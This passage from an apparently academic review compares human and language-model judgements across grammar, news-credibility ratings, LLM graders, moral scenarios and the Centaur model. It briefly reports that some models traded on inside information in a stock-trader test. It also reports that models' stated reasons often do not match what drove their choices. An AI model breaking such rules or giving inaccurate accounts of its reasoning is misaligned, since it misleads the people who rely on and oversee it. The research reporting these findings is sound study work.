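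This supports comparing paired sentences but doesn't show that a model can assess a sentence on its own. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell ordinary English sentences from scrambled ones. Across six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, the probe separated single grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than probability did, and it also worked on languages other than English. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored a grammatical Swedish sentence higher than an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability. The probe was worse than probability at telling plausible events from implausible ones, so it was not just detecting sensible text. These models therefore carried information about grammar that didn't depend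 on a comparison, although a probe can't show that a model uses that information.

Asking differently would have produced more agreement from the start. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) also tested the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. They had it rate sentences against a reference sentence, rate them on a seven-point scale, or choose the better of two. It agreed with linguists on an estimated 89% of 148 grammatical contrasts. That figure isn't directly comparable with 57%, because the study used different sentences and counted whole contrasts rather than single answers. Even so, a model that knew almost no grammar would be unlikely to agree with linguists that often.

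Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call the mistake "auxiliary oversight", overlooking side demands that stop a model from showing what it can do. The idea is useful but easy to abuse, since one can blame almost any failure on the question. Dentella and colleagues measured whether models could give a verdict when asked, while Hu and colleagues used twins to measure what the models had learned about grammar. Both are reasonable to measure, and the verdict also matters for shared judgement. The two measures may also favour different models. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), a study of Gemma 4 and Qwen3, asking worked only with large enough models. In those models, it can be more reliable than probability on sentences unlike the ones they usually write.

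### Whether only the human mind is a black box

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, objects to comparing people and models by their answers at all. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes, but Vannacci argues that only the human mind is one. He says that because we don't fully know how the mind works, we have no rival to the explanation that people understand. In his view, we do know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict tokens, and this explains their answers without invoking understanding. He argues that a machine would have to behave in ways its known mechanism can't fully explain before we could establish that it is intelligent.

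But the training target doesn't determine what a network computes, so two models trained to predict tokens could still produce different judgements of a news site. Geirhos and colleagues note that researchers can inspect every parameter of an image network and still struggle to explain its behaviour. They compare this with the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system biologists have mapped almost completely without fully explaining its behaviour. Wang and colleagues had to search for a signal of grammaticality because they couldn't tell from the training method whether there would be one.

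Vannacci's standard is also one that people couldn't meet. If neuroscientists one day explained everything we say in terms of neurons, it wouldn't follow that we had never understood anything. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's way of solving a problem just because it differs from ours. Their point helps defend the claim that models are competent, but not the claim that models judge as we do, because a difference in mechanism may matter a great deal to the second claim.

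The objection is still partly right. Before another person answers any questions, we have reason to expect her to judge roughly as we do, because she has a similar brain and grew up among people. We have no such reason with a model, so in terms of Bayes' rule, the starting odds of shared understanding are lower. Each agreement on a familiar case also adds less, because the model learned from our verdicts. But researchers can inspect and change a model's internal workings in ways they could never try on a person.

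### Tests that can tell the explanations apart

Three kinds of test can show more than a count of agreements. Researchers can change the wording while keeping the meaning, or the reverse, to see which one the judgements depend on. They can compare the errors that people and models make. They can also alter part of a model's internal activity and see whether its verdict changes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used all three on everyday scenarios, with 142 people and 46 models.

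In one scenario, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant chooses whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. 79% of people correctly chose colder. When the researchers changed "coffee" to "stew", fewer than 1% chose colder, presumably because people associate stew with stoves. Gemma-4-12b was even more sensitive to such changes, and its answers across the variants correlated with people's at 0.40. Others have made similar changes to moral scenarios and to the instructions for Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices.

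Changing the task can also reveal differences between human and AI judgements that agree closely. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes an experiment in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. ChatGPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. When a picture came before the sentence, people's ratings hardly changed, but models' ratings moved towards the middle of the scale. Lappin attributes this to people ignoring the picture while models process it along with the sentence.

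Studdiford and Lupyan found that people and Gemma-4-12b largely got the same kinds of scenario wrong, with a correlation of 0.89. People tended to repeat their errors when they met the same question again, so the errors were not just lapses of attention. The more accurate models matched people less well. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people, and both models avoided many of the mistakes that people made.

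The researchers intervened on attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. They identified heads that responded to the relevant relation, such as north or south, and heads that responded to irrelevant details, such as whether the object to the north was a painting or a mountain. Switching off the detail heads quickly reduced the model's match with people, while switching off the relation heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. The result held across 15 models, but switching off the detail heads also made the models less accurate, so general damage may explain some of the drop.

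Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because both rely on pattern matching. The claim about people still rests on behaviour, because nobody can switch off parts of a person's brain to check it. If they are right, a model can judge as we do by using the same shortcuts, and a model that stops making our mistakes may be judging less as we do.

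## Whether the same verdicts rest on the same criteria

In the longer version of their reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite one experiment, Loru and colleagues' comparison of news ratings, as concrete evidence that models reach the same verdicts as people in a different way. Quattrociocchi co-wrote that study. The six models had agreed with NewsGuard about most of the unreliable sites. To look for signs of how they did this, Loru and colleagues checked which sites the models got wrong, had models rate sites from the address alone, collected the keywords that models gave as reasons, and compared the criteria that people and a model chose.

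### Which sites the models got wrong

The models did worse on reliable sites. Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35% of them and GPT-4o mini rejected 32%. Loru and colleagues suggest that a homepage may not show everything NewsGuard checks, such as whether a site corrects its errors and says who owns it. A person who saw only the homepage would have had the same difficulty.

Loru and colleagues also compared the models with Media Bias/Fact Check, a second rating service, on 916 sites. The models often classified more than 90% of the high- and low-credibility sites correctly. Of the medium-credibility sites, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. Loru and colleagues think this is consistent with a reliance on clear-cut textual cues. But the models had only two labels, neither of which is correct for a medium-credibility site, so they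 may simply have used different thresholds for reliability.

The political pattern is more informative. Loru and colleagues drew 40 sites at random from each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard rating, counted the models' errors, and repeated this 10,000 times. Among sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models rated right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so a model may rate ordinary conservative journalism unreliable because it shares some vocabulary with conspiracy sites. They don't attribute the pattern to partisan preference.

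If so, the models were using a surface cue, since a site's political vocabulary is not in itself a reason to distrust it. Another explanation is that the right-leaning sites that passed may have passed by smaller margins, since NewsGuard scores each site out of 100 and the label depends on a cut-off. Comparing sites with equal scores would help separate the two explanations.

### Rating a site from its address

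Loru and colleagues also gave models nothing but a site's web address. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. For the label "unreliable", precision is the share of the sites a model calls unreliable that really are, and recall is the share of the unreliable sites that it finds. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labelled every site unreliable would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.48, for an F1 of 0.65. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.86 when given the homepage and 0.78 when given only the address. For GPT-4o mini, the homepage raised F1 by only 0.02, from 0.77 to 0.79.

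Loru and colleagues infer that the models may be drawing on what they already associate with an outlet, not assessing its content. That seems right, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that a model rates a site unreliable because the homepage reads like misinformation, since the models here had no homepage to read. Some addresses contain a clue, such as "truth" or "patriot", but otherwise the model must have learned something about the outlet itself.

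An expert could also rate the BBC's site from its address, and we would call that knowledge. Loru and colleagues themselves cite research on "lateral reading", in which professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar site to find out what others say about it, while most people stay on the page. Training a model on a large part of the web does something similar in a way, since the training data includes what others say about many sites.

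The models may have seen the outlets' ratings during training. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings online, and journalists quote NewsGuard's. A model that had learned those ratings would agree with them without applying any criteria. The main experiment doesn't rule this out, because a homepage usually carries the outlet's name. The prompt, which Loru and colleagues printed in an earlier version of the study, told the models to judge only the contents of the page, but an instruction can't remove what a model has learned. Testing the models on homepages without names, or on sites launched after the models were trained, would show how well they do without knowing an outlet's reputation.

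### Keywords as evidence of a method

In response to the same prompt, each model gave three lists of keywords: words that explained its rating, decisive words from the page, and words that summarised the page. For reliable sites, the explanatory keywords referred to neutrality, transparency and factual reporting. For unreliable sites, they referred to misinformation, conspiracy and bias, and the decisive words included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often gave "local news" as a sign of reliability.

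The study's abstract says that models "may rely on lexical associations", but its conclusion says that they do. Sapienza University's press release, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, goes further and says that models identify keywords and do not read content as a person would.

The keywords don't show how the models reached their ratings. The models gave keywords because the prompt asked for them, and a NewsGuard analyst filling in the same form would have done so too. The form also listed the rating before the keywords. A model writes its answer in order, so if it followed the form, the keywords came too late to affect the rating. They may reflect whatever produced the rating, or they may be a plausible justification for it. To show that "deep state" lowered a site's rating, researchers would have to remove the phrase from the page and see whether the rating changed,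 which Loru and colleagues did not do.

One of Loru and colleagues' results counts against the simplest version of the claim. The words that summarised a page were largely the same for reliable and unreliable sites, so the models were not just reacting to topics. They conclude that the difference lies more in how a site presents its subjects than in what it covers, which a careful reader would also consider.

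### Fifty people and a team of agents

For the direct comparison, Loru and colleagues brought 50 Italian adults, with an average age of 28, to a psychology laboratory in Rome. Each participant saw six criteria for judging a news site, dropped one, and ranked the other five. The six were factual accuracy, transparency about ownership, accountability of authors, manipulative language, diversity of perspectives, and professional writing. Participants then visited six Italian news sites, rated each from 1 to 5 on the five criteria they had kept, and answered yes or no to "Is this website reliable?"

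Gemini 2.0 Flash, run as a team of agents, followed the same steps. One agent chose and ranked the criteria after seeing only the site's address. Two others fetched the homepage and up to two articles. Five more each rated the site on one criterion, and a final agent read their assessments and gave a verdict.

Nearly all the participants and agents ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently ranked ownership transparency in the top three, but people rarely chose it and often put it last when they did. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

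People and models both put accuracy first, and nothing in the experiment shows that they meant different things by it. Loru and colleagues nevertheless say that people who prioritise accuracy are probably reasoning about content, while the models' emphasis on it appears to come from lexical associations. But the participants' other choices suggest that people paid more attention to style than the models did. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that people often rely on surface cues and tend to take fluent writing as a sign of truth.

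The participants, whose criteria differed from the model's, also disagreed widely with NewsGuard and the agents on the 27 sites that both participants and agents could rate. The models' verdicts matched those of NewsGuard's staff, who, like the models, use ownership transparency as a criterion. The experiment therefore contains no pair of judges who clearly reached the same verdicts by different criteria. If anything, it suggests that judges who agree on verdicts also tend to share criteria.

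The agents did not match NewsGuard very well on these sites either. They caught every unreliable site but struggled with the reliable ones, as a judge that distrusted nearly everything would. This may be partly because they saw less of each site than the participants did. Participants could browse a site freely, including any page about its owners, while the agents that scored ownership transparency had only the homepage and at most two articles.

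In the earlier version of the study, Loru and colleagues let agents choose their own criteria for 71 outlets. Agents running on Gemini and GPT models most often checked transparency, which suggests that its high rank in the later experiment didn't come only from the list of criteria provided. The Gemini agents read individual articles for 21% of the outlets and searched the web for 23%, while the GPT agents did so for 33% and 20%. Their instructions forbade them to look up people's opinions or ratings of an outlet. This was a reasonable way to keep them from copying the answer, but it also stopped them from reading laterally as a professional would.

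Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the findings differently in their reply. They write that when the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement and explained why, while models gave confident verdicts even when the input signalled uncertainty. This difference would be important, but the main text of the study doesn't report it. The text doesn't mention confidence ratings or inputs that signalled uncertainty, and a yes-or-no question doesn't let anyone withhold judgement. The claim would have to rest on the study's appendix or on other data. The models also had to choose between two labels, so their failure to hedge is not evidence of confidence.

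### Models as graders

Developers increasingly use language models to grade text, especially other models' answers, mainly because models cost less than human graders. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a clinician's assessment of one response cost $9.17, and the most expensive model's cost about 12 cents. To test whether a model can stand in for experts, researchers give both the same texts and criteria, then check whether the model agrees with the experts as closely as the experts agree with one another. This often gives better evidence about criteria than the news experiment does, because the graders score each criterion separately and the model is compared with experts.

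Bavaresco (2025) compared 11 models with human graders on 20 sets of texts, in a benchmark called JUDGE-BENCH. Agreement varied a great deal, depending on which property the graders were judging, how expert the human graders were, and whether a person or a model had written the text. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people and models graded the same material on three scales. Agreement between the two groups changed substantially with the scale, even when each group was consistent within itself, and was highest on a scale from 0 to 5. Any agreement figure therefore depends partly on the scale used.

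*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared how six clinicians and five models from 2025 scored answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda on eleven criteria. A model counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with equivalence on four criteria. MedGemma, Google's medical model, was equivalent on three, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on none. For GPT-5, the paper gives both one and two. Combining models into a weighted jury raised the best result only to five.

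All the models failed on demographic bias, giving virtually all of about 3,000 answers a perfect score, while local clinicians saw bias in some of them. The models and clinicians had the same written criterion but applied it differently. The researchers think the clinicians used contextual knowledge that the rubric didn't contain.

The models also agreed with one another more than the clinicians did. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.53 between pairs of models, 0.32 between pairs of clinicians and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. This suggests that the models shared standards that the clinicians didn't hold. The clinicians agreed too little with one another for any model to have matched all of them closely, but the models agreed with the clinicians even less.

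### Length, position and authorship

A grader may also respond to features outside the listed criteria, of which length is the best known. In the Rwandan study, each standard deviation of extra length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.2 for clinicians and GPT-5, 2.0 for GPT-OSS, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. Longer answers can deserve higher scores because they leave less out. But every model except GPT-5 was too lenient about irrelevant content, where one would expect padding to lower the score.

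Claude's scores were closest to the clinicians', but length affected Claude about as strongly as it affected any grader except Gemini. GPT-5 responded to length just as the clinicians did but scored much more harshly overall. A grader can therefore come close to people's average scores while giving weight to something people mostly ignore. This is much better evidence for Loru and colleagues' general point than their news experiment.

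Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found a similar weakness in German hospital texts. They compared six open-weight models, including GPT-OSS, MedGemma and versions of Qwen3, with clinical experts. One criterion was succinctness. On summaries of clinical reports, every model was off by more than a point on average. On summaries of nursing notes, the same models were off by only 0.31 to 0.65 points, within the limit the researchers had derived from the experts' own disagreements. Anyone who had tested only the nursing notes would have concluded that models and experts shared a standard of brevity.

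Writing the criteria out in more detail didn't reliably help. When Pakull and colleagues added explicit rules to the prompt, some models did worse, especially at judging whether a nursing summary was thorough. On that criterion, the average error ranged from 0.59 to 2.19 points, depending on the model and the prompt.

They also tested whether order matters by having the models choose between two discharge summaries, then choose again with the order swapped. The models reversed their choice in 17 to 34% of pairs. Order is the clearest case of a cue that can't justify a verdict, because it has no bearing on a summary's quality, whereas length might be a sign of completeness and a political slogan might be a sign of carelessness.

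Each pair contained one summary by a person and one by a model, and Pakull and colleagues conclude from the direction of the reversals that the graders also preferred the model's. When the human summary moved from first place to second, MedGemma switched to the model's summary in 32% of pairs and to the human one in only 2%. But a grader that simply favoured whichever summary came first would also switch from the human summary to the model's. Reversals can show that position matters, but evidence of a preference for one author has to come from the choices that stay the same in both orders, or from the total votes.

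Other evidence for such a preference is mixed. In the Rwandan study, the odds of a higher score were 1.66 times as high when Gemini graded answers from its own family of models, and 1.23 times as high for GPT-5. GPT-OSS showed no clear preference, and MedGemma gave its own family lower scores. The clinicians favoured answers written by clinicians more strongly than any model favoured its own family's, with odds of a higher score 2.65 times as high. These figures don't prove bias, because the preferred answers may have been better. Clinicians in Rwanda, for example, may well write better advice for Rwandan health workers than models do.

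When a model favours its own writing, supporters of the wording view can easily explain it. A model gives high probability to text like its own, so if probability influences its verdicts, it should overrate what it writes. But people also tend to like their own work, so the preference alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

These differences can change decisions even when overall agreement seems high. On the two sets of summaries that graders scored one at a time, the models' chance-corrected agreement with the experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.87. But Pakull and colleagues found that replacing the expert panel with a model changed 57.2% of the quality categories and the winner in 41.7% of the paired comparisons. The model missed 10.2% of the clinical errors.

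### The reason given and the reason that worked

Rankings of criteria, lists of keywords and written justifications all depend on what judges say about their reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared what models said about their reasons with what their choices implied. They tested four fairly small models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

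In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs to give patients the best outcome over five years. A table rated each drug low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and neither drug was better on everything. After choosing, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. Other problems had the same structure but concerned public policies or software.

Freedman and Toni used 400 problems of each kind to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. Their formula for the probability p that the model chooses drug A is

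log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ βᵢ · dᵢ

where dᵢ is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute i, and βᵢ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose the weights are 2 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety and 0.4 for durability, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on durability, while B is two levels better on safety. The contributions are +2.0, +0.8 and −2.4, which add up to 0.4 and give A a 60% chance. Efficacy contributes most on A's side, so it counts as the driver of the choice. If the model chooses A and says "durability", its stated reason differs from the one that best explains what it did.

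On 100 new problems of each kind, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices. The attribute the model named was the driver in 61.0% of cases. To check that the models weren't naming attributes at random, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these in at most 0.3% of cases.

On average, the stated reasons revealed little more than the choices did, despite matching the driver 61% of the time. A drug usually beats its rival on only one or two attributes, so if Freedman and Toni drew the levels evenly, a model that named one of its chosen drug's advantages at random would match the driver roughly 50 to 60% of the time. The match also could not go much above 80%, because when the formula predicts the wrong choice, its driver is a point in favour of the drug the model rejected, and the model would hardly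 give that as its reason. Some models did much better than the average. With extended reasoning, GPT-5-mini named the driver in 85% of the policy cases. Reasoning raised the match for both GPT-5 models and for Qwen3 in all three sets of problems, but lowered it for Ministral.

Many mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed almost equally. The model named something other than the top attribute 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where one attribute clearly dominated.

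Unlike Loru and colleagues, Freedman and Toni also tested what happened when they removed information. In 314 cases where the stated reason differed from the inferred driver, they removed one or the other from the table. Removing the driver changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the stated reason. The stated reasons had some influence, but the models had often named the less important factor.

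People also misreport their reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had influenced them, nearly all said no. Position had much the same effect on the models that reversed their verdicts on discharge summaries.

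In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen the face in front of them, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by citing what would plausibly lead someone to make it, instead of by observing their own thinking. Their evidence included outsiders who had only heard about a situation and gave the same explanations as the people in it. Freedman and Toni got a similar result with models. They had a fresh run of each model score how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. It identified the attribute that drove the choice in 61.3% of cases, so a model that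 had just chosen had no clear advantage in explaining the choice. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse models of giving a plausible reason in place of the real one, but this by itself doesn't distinguish models from people.

The rankings in the news experiment may not show what either group relied on. Participants and agents ranked their criteria before they saw a page, and a person who puts accuracy first may still reject a site because of its sensational headlines. Researchers could check this with Freedman and Toni's method. The 50 participants gave about 300 verdicts, each with ratings on five criteria, so researchers could estimate which ratings best predicted a "yes". They could do the same for a current model on a few hundred sites, then compare how strongly each criterion predicted the verdicts of people and of the model.

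## Tests that change the meaning and keep the form

Freedman and Toni found what influenced a model by removing one attribute from a table. A researcher can run a similar test on ordinary sentences by changing one word, or even one letter, so that a sentence describes a different act but looks almost the same. Someone who judges the act should then change their verdict, while a program that relies on the wording should mostly repeat the old one.

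### From shaming to shaving

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate how moral the acts were in 464 short scenarios from earlier psychology experiments. The wrong acts ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. The researchers took this as a sign that models could replace human participants in some studies.

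Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, predicted that AI and human judgements would no longer match when the meaning of a scenario changed. They argued that training on text leads a model to respond similarly to similar strings of tokens, even when the situations differ. They put 30 of the scenarios into a common format and wrote a second version of each, with nearly the same words but a different meaning. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him".

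The researchers asked 374 American adults to rate either the originals or the new versions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They gave the same instructions, with a few rated examples, to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on the results of psychology experiments. They averaged ten ratings per sentence from each model.

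| | Correlation with people, original sentences | Correlation with people, reworded sentences | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

For the elder's beard, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved when the prisoners were rightfully convicted (−1.35), but GPT-4o mini approved of both almost equally (3.86 and 3.81). People's average rating changed sign in eight of the 30 scenarios, compared with none for GPT-4o mini.

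A model only had to tell good acts from bad ones to reach a near-perfect correlation on the original sentences. People rated 16 of the acts above 2 and the other 14 below −1.9. A program that gave every good act 1 and every bad act −1 would also correlate with people's average ratings at 0.99.

Even the lower correlations on the reworded sentences overstate how well the models did. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the *original* sentences correlated with people's ratings of the reworded ones at 0.52, and its ratings of the reworded sentences correlated only 0.01 higher. GPT-3.5's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.46. Llama's rose from 0.55 to 0.64 and Centaur's from 0.56 to 0.61, though with only 30 sentences, differences of this size could be chance.

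GPT-4o mini did respond to some of the changes. When Person X set traps for rats instead of stray cats, its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59, while people's rose from −2.78 to 1.24. Its ratings also rose when Person X copied a classmate's notes instead of the answers to an exam (−3.80 to −2.37), and when Person X took a wounded fighter's hand instead of breaking it (−3.94 to −2.59). Trapping rats and copying notes are common topics, unlike shaving a local elder, so the model's ratings may have changed most where the new wording was also familiar.

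### Whether the models saw a typing error

Many of the new sentences are strange. Person X closes the elevator door on "an elderly mosquito", offers to help a neighbour paint his dog, or rescues a tree from an injured kitten. A reader might reasonably take such a sentence for a slip and rate the act the writer probably meant. People sometimes do this too, as when they answer a question about how many animals Moses took on the ark without noticing that the ark was Noah's. The participants gave an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, which suggests that some of them read it as "across".

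Schröder and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling both people and models that surprising words were not errors. An instruction may not be enough, so the best evidence comes from new sentences with nothing odd to correct. In one original sentence, Person X took a shortcut during a marathon in order to win, while in the new version Person X "ran on the course during the marathon in order to win", as runners are supposed to. People's average rating rose from −2.51 to 1.22, but GPT-4o mini's went from −3.80 to −3.90, which is close to the worst possible rating.

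In another original scenario, someone found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner. In the new version, the finder looks for the key, which is an ordinary thing for a dishonest person to do. People's average rating fell from 3.36 to −0.47, but GPT-4o mini's rose slightly, from 3.64 to 3.74. Neither slips nor noise in the human data can explain results like these. People disagreed more about the reworded sentences, but with nearly 200 raters for each version, the typical error in an average rating was only about 0.16.

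A more direct test would have the model describe what Person X did before rating it. If the model wrote that the elder was getting a shave and still answered −3.8, its verdict would not depend on its reading of the sentence. If it wrote that "shave" must be a typo for "shame", the verdict would at least fit the act it described. Current models tend to write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may well do better here. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 30 scenarios on 2026 models, and the original sentences and ratings are now online, where later models can learn them.

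### Moral tests on newer models

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies details known to change people's verdicts, such as how emotional the description is, how close the people involved are to one another and how directly someone causes the harm. Most of the 22 models changed their verdicts too. This shows that many models are sensitive to the details of a case, but not that they change their verdicts when people would.

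Models also respond to changes that arguably shouldn't matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict the same and changed how the story was told. Shifting the point of view reversed 21 to 27% of four models' verdicts, and cues that pushed towards blaming or excusing the narrator reversed 9 to 12%. A change of narrator can sway people too, so these figures need a human comparison before they count as evidence of a difference between models and people.

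Greater stability is also hard to interpret. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses a published scenario in which a model acting as a stock trader has a chance to trade on inside information. Morally irrelevant changes of wording strongly affected how often four models broke the rules. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke them in 27,000 trials with altered wording. These three may recognise insider trading however it is described, or they may have learned to refuse this particular scenario, which had been public for some time. The paper's main experiment uses new scenarios for that reason.

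The wording of a scoring rubric can affect a model's score as much as the wording of the question. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, attributes much of the models' poor performance on one kind of test to how the rubrics were written.

A model can also change its verdict in the right direction while understanding the act differently from people. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two groups of people. In the story they judged, a physician discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. On a six-point scale, people rated the physician's character 1.23 points higher for reporting the fraud than for staying silent, and the models rated it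 0.62 to 2.61 points higher.

People and the models disagreed about why the physician reported the fraud. People rated a physician who reported it as no more concerned to help others than one who kept quiet (a change of −0.01), while all five models rated the one who reported it as more concerned, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also suspected the physician who reported it of more hostility towards colleagues (+0.66), while the models' hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently. Suspected hostility was also less closely related to the character rating in four of the five models than in people. Wu and Dreher point out that these ratings came from the same response, so they don't show whether people or models inferred a motive first and then judged the character. Even so, people and models can agree about who behaved well while disagreeing about motives, which would matter if the physician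 later turned out to have gained from the report.

A different check is to look inside the network. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 227 pairs of short phrases that differ in only one respect. In some pairs one version breaks a moral standard, and in others it breaks a standard of prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence. The researchers looked for the attention heads that changed the answer in 14 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. In every model, the heads that mattered for moral verdicts mattered about as much for the other kinds. This was nearly as true when the prompt left out the word "morally", so the heads were not just responding to that word. The models also represented which kind of standard was at issue, but removing that information weakened their moral verdicts by only a few per cent. These small models seem to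 have a general way of telling acceptable conduct from unacceptable, which they apply to both moral and non-moral standards.

### Transparent containers

Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand false beliefs. In one, a bag full of popcorn has a label that reads "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen inside the bag, finds it and reads the label. The psychologist then asks the child what Sam thinks is in the bag. The correct answer is chocolate, and a child who says popcorn has confused what is true with what Sam believes.

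Michal Kosinski reported that language models did about as well on false-belief stories as nine-year-old children, as Schröder and colleagues recount. Other researchers then changed details of the stories. In one version, the bag labelled "chocolate" is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn inside, but models of the time still answered that Sam expected chocolate. Characters who read a misleading label in these stories usually form a false belief, and the models followed that pattern even though Sam could see what was in the bag. The models may still have represented what Sam could see, but if so, that representation didn't determine their answer.

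To show that people understand such situations and models only match patterns, researchers have to give people equally tricky questions. Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, asked both people and models about everyday situations. They were interested in tests such as Winograd schemas, with sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Working out that "it" is the trophy is supposed to require picturing the situation. The models sometimes gave right answers for the wrong reasons. They also made mistakes that looked catastrophic but were often of a kind that people make too. In a later experiment with coffee and stew, a stove also misled almost everyone. A model's failure on an altered item shows a difference from people only if people pass that item, as they did when they rated the marathon runner.

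### A model trained on ten million choices

Centaur was meant to match people much more widely. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices, with each person's session written out as text. They then produced Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B further on these transcripts. They scored its predictions only on the tokens that recorded a participant's choice, so it learned to predict what people do in experiments rather than how experimenters write instructions.

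At each choice, Centaur reads the instructions and everything that has happened to this participant so far, including the participant's earlier choices. It then gives a probability to each possible response. The score for one choice is the negative log-likelihood, the same penalty that networks receive in training, here with natural logarithms:

−ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the response the person actually made. Lower is better, and with two options, guessing scores ln 2, or 0.69.

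Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. On their choices, Centaur averaged 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. A model would score 0.44 if it gave a probability of 64% to every response people made, and 0.56 if it gave 57%. People are partly unpredictable, which limits how much any model can improve, and Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

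Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the experiments. In one experiment, people search for treasure by choosing a spaceship, which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes goes to another. Centaur was trained on this version but not on one that replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. It scored 0.51 on the magic carpet version, against 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for the specialised model (lower is better). Here the words changed but the problem stayed the same, which is the reverse of turning "shame" into "shave". Centaur also predicted choices among three options after training on similar experiments with two, and it beat Llama on a kind of logic question that wasn't in its training.

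Predicting each choice from a person's real earlier choices is easier than behaving like a person throughout. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur complete whole sessions, feeding its own choices back to it. In a gambling task with two options, it earned an average of 54.1 points to people's 52.8 and tried the less familiar option about as often as they did. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves 64% of the time but an artificial player's only 35% of the time.

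Nevertheless, Centaur did no better than Llama on Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios. Training on ten million human choices had not made its ratings reflect that the marathon runner was now following the rules, or at least not enough to bring them closer to people's.

### What Centaur can do without the instructions

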